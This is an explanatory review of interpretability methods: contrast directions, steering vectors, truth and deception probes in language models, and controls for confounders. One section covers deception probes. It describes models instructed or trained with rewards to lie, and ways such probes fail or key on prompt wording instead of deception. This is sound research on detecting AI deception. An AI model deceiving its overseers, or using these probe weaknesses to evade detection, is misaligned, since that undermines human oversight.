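In this comparison, "one-sided" describes how the researchers set up the contrast, not how the network stores the property. The results therefore don't show that networks store these properties as one-sided detectors, or that it makes no difference whether they use detectors or signed axes. A one-sided feature for "she" still comes from subtracting "he", rather than a neutral word, from "she". For a property with two values, this gives essentially the pairwise direction again. In all six models, CAA's pairwise and one-sided scores are identical for gender, emotion and pronoun number, the three tasks with two classes.

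With three classes, the one-sided contrast subtracts a mixture of the other two. Suppose a network stores English, French and German on three perpendicular axes, so that none is the opposite of another. The one-sided directions for English and French are then

$$\left(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(-\tfrac12, 1, -\tfrac12\right).$$

Their cosine is −0.5, the same value that centring gives for three unrelated classes. The apparent opposition comes from the subtraction.

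The scores can't distinguish the two kinds of storage either, even though the detection test includes neutral examples. In both earlier toy networks, the one with detectors and the one with a signed axis, the reading along the contrast direction (1, −1) is 1 for a man, −1 for a woman and 0 for a person of unstated gender. The direction therefore detects gender equally well in both networks.

The intervention score also cannot replace the one-sided interventions described earlier, because it measures only the target's probability. If steering makes "he" less likely, the score is the same whether "she" or a neutral word becomes more likely.

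In the emotion task, some directions detected positive emotion much better than negative emotion, or the reverse, depending on the model and method. This weakly suggests that the two are not equally spread out at equal distances on either side of neutral. But the emotion data had only 200 test examples, and one kind of emotion may have been more varied or harder to recognise.

### Perturbing activations along a contrast direction

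The tests described so far start with a property and measure how well a direction detects or changes it. In preliminary experiments in 2026, other researchers instead tried to recognise a network's features by how strongly the network reacts to any change along a direction.

The researchers started from the idea that a network with features in superposition must suppress interference between those features to compute reliably. They therefore expected the network to treat a small push in a random direction as noise, with little effect on later layers, while a push along a true feature direction would have a large effect.

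The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, and contrasted English with Mandarin, male with female, and Python with Haskell. For each contrast, the researchers took 30 matched prompts per class, such as "The sun rises in the" in English and Mandarin, and subtracted one class's average activation from the other's to get the contrast direction. They then took ten held-out prompts from one class and, at an early layer, gradually rotated the last token's activation towards the contrast direction, keeping its length constant. They measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved.

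For comparison, they also pushed the activations along two other kinds of direction:

- **SAE directions.** These were the dictionary directions of ten of the latents that were most active on the prompt. Latents chosen at random, or chosen because they were active on the opposite class, gave similar results.
- **Random directions.** These were differences between the activations of randomly chosen web texts. They are a harder baseline than random numbers, because they favour directions along which real activations vary a lot.

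In all three models, later layers began to respond at much smaller angles along the contrast directions than along the others. Most SAE directions behaved like random ones. The result also held when the researchers added the direction without keeping the length constant, and when they measured the change in the model's predictions. In Gemma, the difference was smaller but still clear when they pushed at layer 8 instead of layer 2.

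These results suggest that contrast directions matter more in the network's computation than single SAE directions. The researchers hope the test can identify features. They call contrast directions their best guess at some true feature directions, and regard the SAE result as evidence that SAEs have not found the features the model computes with.

Another explanation is that the difference between the average Mandarin and English activations points from the English prompts to a region where the network has many real activations. If we add enough of this difference to the activation for an English prompt, we get something like the activation for the Mandarin version. Later layers then process it as they normally process Mandarin, which is very different from how they process English. If we instead take a random difference, such as the activation for a football report minus the activation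 for a recipe, and add it to the activation for a sentence about the sun, we are unlikely to get an activation that any real text produces.

A strong response to moving along a direction doesn't show that the direction is a *single* feature. Suppose Mandarin differs from English in 16 perpendicular features, each by one unit. The whole difference is four units long, so moving four units along it changes each feature by one unit. Moving four units along a single feature changes it by four times the normal amount and leaves the other 15 unchanged. The resulting activation may not correspond to any real text, so the network might respond weakly even though that direction is a true feature. Testing latents that were active on the opposite class doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers pushed along them one at a time.

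The network may respond early to contrast directions because they represent features, or only because they lead towards activations of real text. Pushing an activation straight towards that of an unrelated real text would help separate these explanations, because that direction also leads to real data but mixes many features. If the network responded as early as it does to the contrast directions, the test would be detecting real data rather than features. If it responded much later, the case for features would be stronger. Pairs of texts that differ in only one small respect would help less, because moving from one to the other changes a single feature and also leads to real data, as when a sentence about a man is changed to be about a woman.

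We also can't tell what changed from the size of the response. The researchers checked this in Qwen for English and Mandarin. At an angle of about 20 degrees, up to roughly 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin, and the text began to change at about the point where later layers began to respond. So this direction controls the output language, although how well it steered depended on the prompt and the concept.

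### Is the comparison fair?

A contrast direction has an advantage in these tests because researchers construct it from labelled examples, and it can point in any direction in the space. With an SAE, they can only use those examples to choose among directions that are already fixed. If a property is spread equally over $n$ perpendicular latents, the contrast direction can combine all of them, while the best single latent has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt n$ with that combination, or 0.5 for four latents and 0.25 for 16.

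Whether this comparison is unfair depends on the goal. It is fair for detecting or changing a property that we can already name and illustrate, because the labels are available and there is no reason to ignore them. For this purpose, a method that requires training thousands of latents should do at least as well as subtracting two averages to be worth the trouble.

The comparison is much less fair as a test of whether SAEs find the network's own features. The network may represent "Mandarin", a natural category for us, as a combination of many features. In that case, a good SAE should score worse than the contrast direction, because no single latent should represent the whole combination. An SAE could also score worse because it has split one real feature into several latents or missed the feature, and we can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone.

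A fairer test would give both methods the same labelled examples, allow weighted combinations of latents, and choose layers and latents separately for detection and for steering. It would also measure side effects, which might favour single latents if contrast directions combine several properties. Even this test would not measure how well an SAE finds properties that nobody thought to look for, which is the main reason to train one. AxBench and Drechsel and Herbold's study both specify the concept in advance, so a latent for an unexpected property does not improve the SAE's score.

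## When a contrast direction captures the wrong thing

Labelled pairs give contrast directions an advantage over sparse latents, but the quality of the pairs limits how good a direction can be. The two members of a pair may differ in something the researcher didn't intend. A direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another. The difference vectors may point in such different directions that their average fits few of the inputs. And some properties don't lie along a line, so no single direction can represent them.

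### Deception probes and the instructions behind them

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to detect when a language model is being deceptive. Both members of each training pair contain the same response, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", but one follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the other follows the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest" (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*). The probe learns to tell from the activations at the response which instruction preceded it. It doesn't see the last five tokens, which might reveal whether the statement is true. The original probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

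Both members of each pair contain the same response, so its topic and length cancel out. But the instructions differ in more than honesty. The deceptive instruction also calls for a more unusual character, and a true statement would fail to follow it. Because the researchers supply the responses, the probe's training data includes no lies that the model chose to tell.

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a dataset where the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on one where the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, a customer asks whether the company knew about software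 problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the probe flags the truthful answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. Wording explained about as much (71.0%) in Llama 3.3 70B. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than any particular content. The results fit that conclusion, but they would be much the same if the probes detected something else that the instructions change, such as role-play. The share for layers is low partly because the Gemma probes came from only three layers.

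von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested directly whether probes rely on the instructions. They asked three models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of, say, a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The assistant answered truthfully and the characters didn't. In this form, a probe can get every answer right by recognising the system prompt (the opening instruction that sets up the role). So they ran a second test that placed both answers after the *same* character's prompt.

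A further test separated truth from obedience. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)", which is true but disobeys the formatting instruction, with "[11]", which is false but obeys it. The AUROCs for five of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
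| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, plain and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair probe did worse than chance once the system prompt no longer revealed the answer. The probe trained on pairs that shared a prompt performed about as well as before, which is good evidence that the design of the pairs caused the first probe's failure. But the second probe failed the obedience test almost completely, because truth and obedience can still be correlated when the prompts match.

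The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own fix. They added questions where the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, and labelled the answers by whether they were true. The perfect score on obedience is expected, since they built the training data to separate truth from obedience. The 0.976 is more impressive because the characters were not in the probe's training data. This approach requires someone to think of each confounder and write examples that separate it from truth, and some confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and on two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

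Some of these results may not be errors. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the model's usual answer as a lie, even if the model is only playing a role. Someone who wants to detect an intention to mislead might prefer a probe that doesn't flag a model that is role-playing a flat-earther.

Jayabahu (2026) reduces the problem to a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but flip for a rival. If we train a probe for the true bit only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the labels can't determine which of them the probe learns, much as the CCS loss couldn't single out truth. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that learned the expected answer will rank the true bits in reverse.

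This happened in a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned from rewards to deceive rivals. At the final layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on conversations with rivals, while one trained on both kinds of conversation had 1.000. A very low score therefore doesn't show that a deceptive model has stopped representing the truth. However, the second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, and since the prompt states the bit, the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. Training on both kinds of conversation also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which are hard to get outside a game.

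Natarajan and colleagues instead recommend training a separate probe for each type of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels. A single probe chosen on separate examples reached only 0.721. On artificial datasets where they knew the type in advance, the matching probe beat the default one in 12 of 16 cases. The approach is therefore useful mainly to someone who knows what kind of deception to expect.

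### Truth directions under negation

Researchers can avoid instructions and compare true statements with false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this in *The Geometry of Truth*, using LLaMA-2 models and simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Within each dataset, true and false statements usually separated along a clear direction, but that direction wasn't always the same across datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y", so a truth probe trained on one dataset would classify the other's true statements as false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two datasets shared a direction.

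In the 13-billion-parameter model, the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, perpendicular somewhat later, and finally aligned.

Marks and Tegmark explain this by proposing that the model represents both truth and something like close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. Association therefore predicts truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones.

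Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a formula. They approximate the activation of a statement as

$$\hat a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The *general truth direction* $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The *polarity-sensitive direction* $t_P$ reverses when the statement is negated.

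To see how a probe can fail, let $t_G$ be (1, 0), let $t_P$ be (0, 2), and ignore $\mu$. If we use only plain statements, the mean difference between true and false is (1, 2) minus (−1, −2), which is (2, 4). The readings along this direction are:

| Statement | True? | Activation | Reading along (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 2) | 10 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | (−1, −2) | −10 |
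| Paris is not in Japan | yes | (1, −2) | −6 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 2) | 6 |

The direction classifies every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. The second coordinate is positive whenever the sentence mentions France, so in this example it could equally represent association.

Negated statements alone would give (2, −4), and averaging the two directions gives (2, 0), which lies along $t_G$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the cosine between the truth directions for plain and negated statements is

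$$\frac{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + \lVert t_P\rVert^2}.$$

This is −0.6 in the example. It is close to −1 when $t_P$ is much longer than $t_G$, 0 when they are equally long, and close to 1 when $t_G$ is much longer. If $t_G$ grows relative to $t_P$ from layer to layer, we would expect the stages that Marks and Tegmark saw.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in LLaMA3-8B from statements on six topics and found a similar pair in several other models. $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. $t_P$ had an AUROC near 1 for plain statements and near 0 for negated ones. A classifier based on $t_G$ was about 94% accurate on topics left out of its training, and it worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or".

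It was also 94% accurate at distinguishing 49 lies from 55 truthful replies in role-play scenarios, compared with 79% for an ordinary logistic probe. However, each scenario had one version with an incentive to lie and one without, so some of the answers may have been predictable from the prompts, as in von Klinski and colleagues' first test.

The fix is to include negated statements in the training data, which is easy when we only have to add "not". Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites also improved accuracy on other kinds of statement. But it didn't always increase a direction's effect on the model's output. They shifted activations along each direction and measured how far the 13-billion-parameter model's output about a Spanish translation moved from "false" to "true", where 1 means that it labeled a false statement "true" as confidently as a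 true one. Adding negated statements about cities raised the effect of the mean difference from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, and Marks and Tegmark don't know why.

This repair also covers only the kinds of variation that the researchers thought of. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that truth directions change considerably between layers, between factual and reasoning tasks, and with the instructions in the prompt. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that a truth direction carried over well between short conversations that end in a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier. Adding the same phrase to the end of every conversation helped a lot, but it also changed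 the text that the model processes. The probe in the fourth row of the earlier table, which was trained on plain and negated facts like these, did well with the flat-earthers and badly on obedience.

### Difference vectors that disagree

Steering with a contrast direction can shift a model's average behaviour as intended while shifting many individual answers the opposite way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this with contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they steered at seven strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and checked whether the model's preference for the intended answer rose with the strength. For several datasets, it fell for almost half the questions.

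*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 36 datasets with the same Llama model. Steering moved about a third of the answers the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

An average effect can hide such reversals. Suppose half the pairs differ by (4, 1) and the other half by (−2, 1), perhaps because the dataset mixes two behaviours under one name. The mean difference is (1, 1). If the effect of steering on each question is the dot product of the steering vector and that question's difference vector, steering with the mean has an effect of 4 + 1 = 5 on the first half and −2 + 1 = −1 on the second. The average effect is 2, so steering seems to work, although half the answers move the wrong way.

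More contrast pairs won't help. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from different samples of 200–500 pairs were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Steering with these vectors was still unreliable because the average vector was wrong for many questions.

Checking how closely each pair's difference vector aligns with the mean is more useful. In the example, the cosines are 0.86 for the first kind of pair and −0.32 for the second. Braun and colleagues computed these cosines for 250 training pairs in each dataset. Where the cosines were high, steering had larger effects and moved fewer answers the wrong way. In the datasets hardest to steer, the difference vectors pointed in widely scattered directions, some perpendicular to the mean. Steering also tended to work better when the positive and negative activations separated more cleanly along the mean difference.

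This check takes almost no extra computation, because we already have the difference vectors. But it can only show that steering may fail. To fix the problem, we would have to split the behaviour into narrower ones, which requires new labels and leaves fewer pairs for each. Tan and colleagues suggest trying to find such sub-behaviours automatically in future work.

High agreement between difference vectors doesn't prove that a direction is good either. In the earlier example where the positive sentence was always longer, the difference vectors were identical and all of them contained length. Low agreement can also be harmless, because a lot of random variation that doesn't affect the behaviour will lower the cosines even though averaging recovers the right direction.

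The answer letters also affect steering. Tan and colleagues balanced A and B in the training pairs, so the letters should cancel in the average. Even so, the corrigibility vector steered the model more easily when the intended answer was B, and a self-awareness vector worked more easily when it was A. Balancing removes the letter from the vector, but the model can still be easier to steer towards one letter than the other. On some datasets, the letters and the choice between "Yes" and "No" accounted for much of the variation between questions.

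The wording of the prompts also matters. Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied, for example, in whether an instruction or worked examples came before the question. All seven types had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. But vectors built from the same questions could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. So two vectors that steer about equally well may represent different things.

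### Properties that don't lie on a line

Some models place the days of the week on a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found the seven days at the corners of a heptagon and the twelve months at the corners of a dodecagon. Any two days make a valid contrast pair, but the direction we get depends on which two we choose.

Put Monday on a circle of radius 1 at an angle of 0°, with the other days following at steps of 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The difference vector from one day to the next then turns by 51.4° at every step:

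| Difference vector | Cosine with Monday to Tuesday |
|---|---|
| Monday to Tuesday | 1 |
| Tuesday to Wednesday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday to Thursday | −0.22 |
| Thursday to Friday | −0.90 |
| Friday to Saturday | −0.90 |
| Saturday to Sunday | −0.22 |
| Sunday to Monday | 0.62 |

The seven vectors add up to zero, so a researcher who averaged them to find a direction for "one day later" would get nothing at all. Contrasts between days that aren't neighbours don't help. Any two pairs that share a day, such as Monday–Tuesday and Monday–Wednesday, give different directions. (Some pairs without a shared day are parallel. The 21 pairs lie along seven different lines.)

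The Monday-to-Tuesday vector can give misleading results on other days. Friday is on the far side of the circle, but its reading along this direction is exactly halfway between Monday's and Tuesday's. Adding the vector to Friday gives a point somewhat outside the circle whose nearest day is Thursday, so the vector moves Friday about one day back instead of one day forward.

We can fix this by using two directions instead of one. We average the activations for each day, find the plane that contains the seven averages, and describe each day by its angle in that plane. To steer, we rotate the activation in the plane instead of adding a fixed vector. This requires examples of all seven days rather than two, and we have to know or discover the shape, which could take much more work if it is more complicated than a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) treats such curved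 arrangements (*manifolds*) as something that methods for finding features should recover.

Even when the points form a circle, positions between them on the curve may not represent anything. The 2024 paper reported that in Mistral 7B, "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences with 22 clock times on each day. The time shifted the activation around the circle in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size, and 99.8% of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the circle.

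Gupta and colleagues then steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted. A step of the same length along the part of the early–late difference outside the plane changed it by one or two hours. When they moved the activation around the circle at an early layer, the later layers responded little near each day and strongly in between. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary text, the activations also clustered around the seven days, with empty gaps between the clusters.

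For this model, seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle seem a better description than a continuous ring. The two-dimensional fix is still the right way to tell the days apart or turn one into another. But the point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle doesn't represent midnight, and a researcher who fitted a smooth curve through the seven points could easily think it did.

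### Controls

**Shuffled labels** show how good a direction we could get by chance. For a mean difference, we choose at random which member of each pair counts as positive and recompute the average. With 100 pairs, the result is typically a tenth as long as a single difference vector, so if the real mean isn't clearly longer than that, the pairs provide no evidence of a shared direction. Probes need this control even more, because in a space with 4,000 dimensions a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of a few hundred examples perfectly, which makes its training accuracy uninformative. On new examples, probes trained on shuffled labels should average 50%. Shuffling can rule out chance but not a confounder, because it also breaks the link between the confounder and the labels.

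**Counterbalanced pairs** rule out a particular confounder as the source of the average difference. Researchers can counterbalance only the confounders they have thought of, and the model's response may still depend on a counterbalanced confounder, as it did with the answer letters in Tan and colleagues' work. Counterbalancing the test examples is just as important. For example, the deception probes looked good until they were tested on true and false answers that followed the same system prompt.

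Testing on **new templates** rules out a direction that depends on the wording of the training examples. We have to hold out whole templates, because randomly held-out examples share the training wording. Some of the new templates should reverse the suspected confounder, as negation does for association. We also have to test the *same* direction each time. When Jayabahu trained a new probe for each of 14 system prompts, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which suggested that the prompts drastically changed how the model represented the bit. But a single probe applied to all 14 prompts scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

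**Neutral examples** show how a probe responds to inputs from neither class. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions gives false alarms on harmless fiction, but only a test on such fiction reveals this. Natarajan and colleagues therefore report scores relative to the typical score on ordinary requests. As we saw earlier, neutral examples can also help distinguish a signed axis from two detectors.

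Interventions rule out the possibility that a direction only captures information the model doesn't use. They need their own control, such as a random direction of the same length. How well a direction detects a concept can differ from how well it steers the model, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that this can also happen with deception.

But a successful intervention doesn't show that a direction represents what we think it does. Marks and Tegmark computed one direction by comparing likely and unlikely last words in text unrelated to facts. On some datasets, probes trained on this text classified true and false statements worse than chance. Yet shifting activations along the mean difference changed the 13-billion-parameter model's true-or-false output on false Spanish translations by 0.70, close to the 0.85 for the best truth direction. Truth and likelihood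 had a correlation of 0.95 in those translations. To find out which of the two a direction represents, we would have to repeat the intervention on statements where the likely answer is false.
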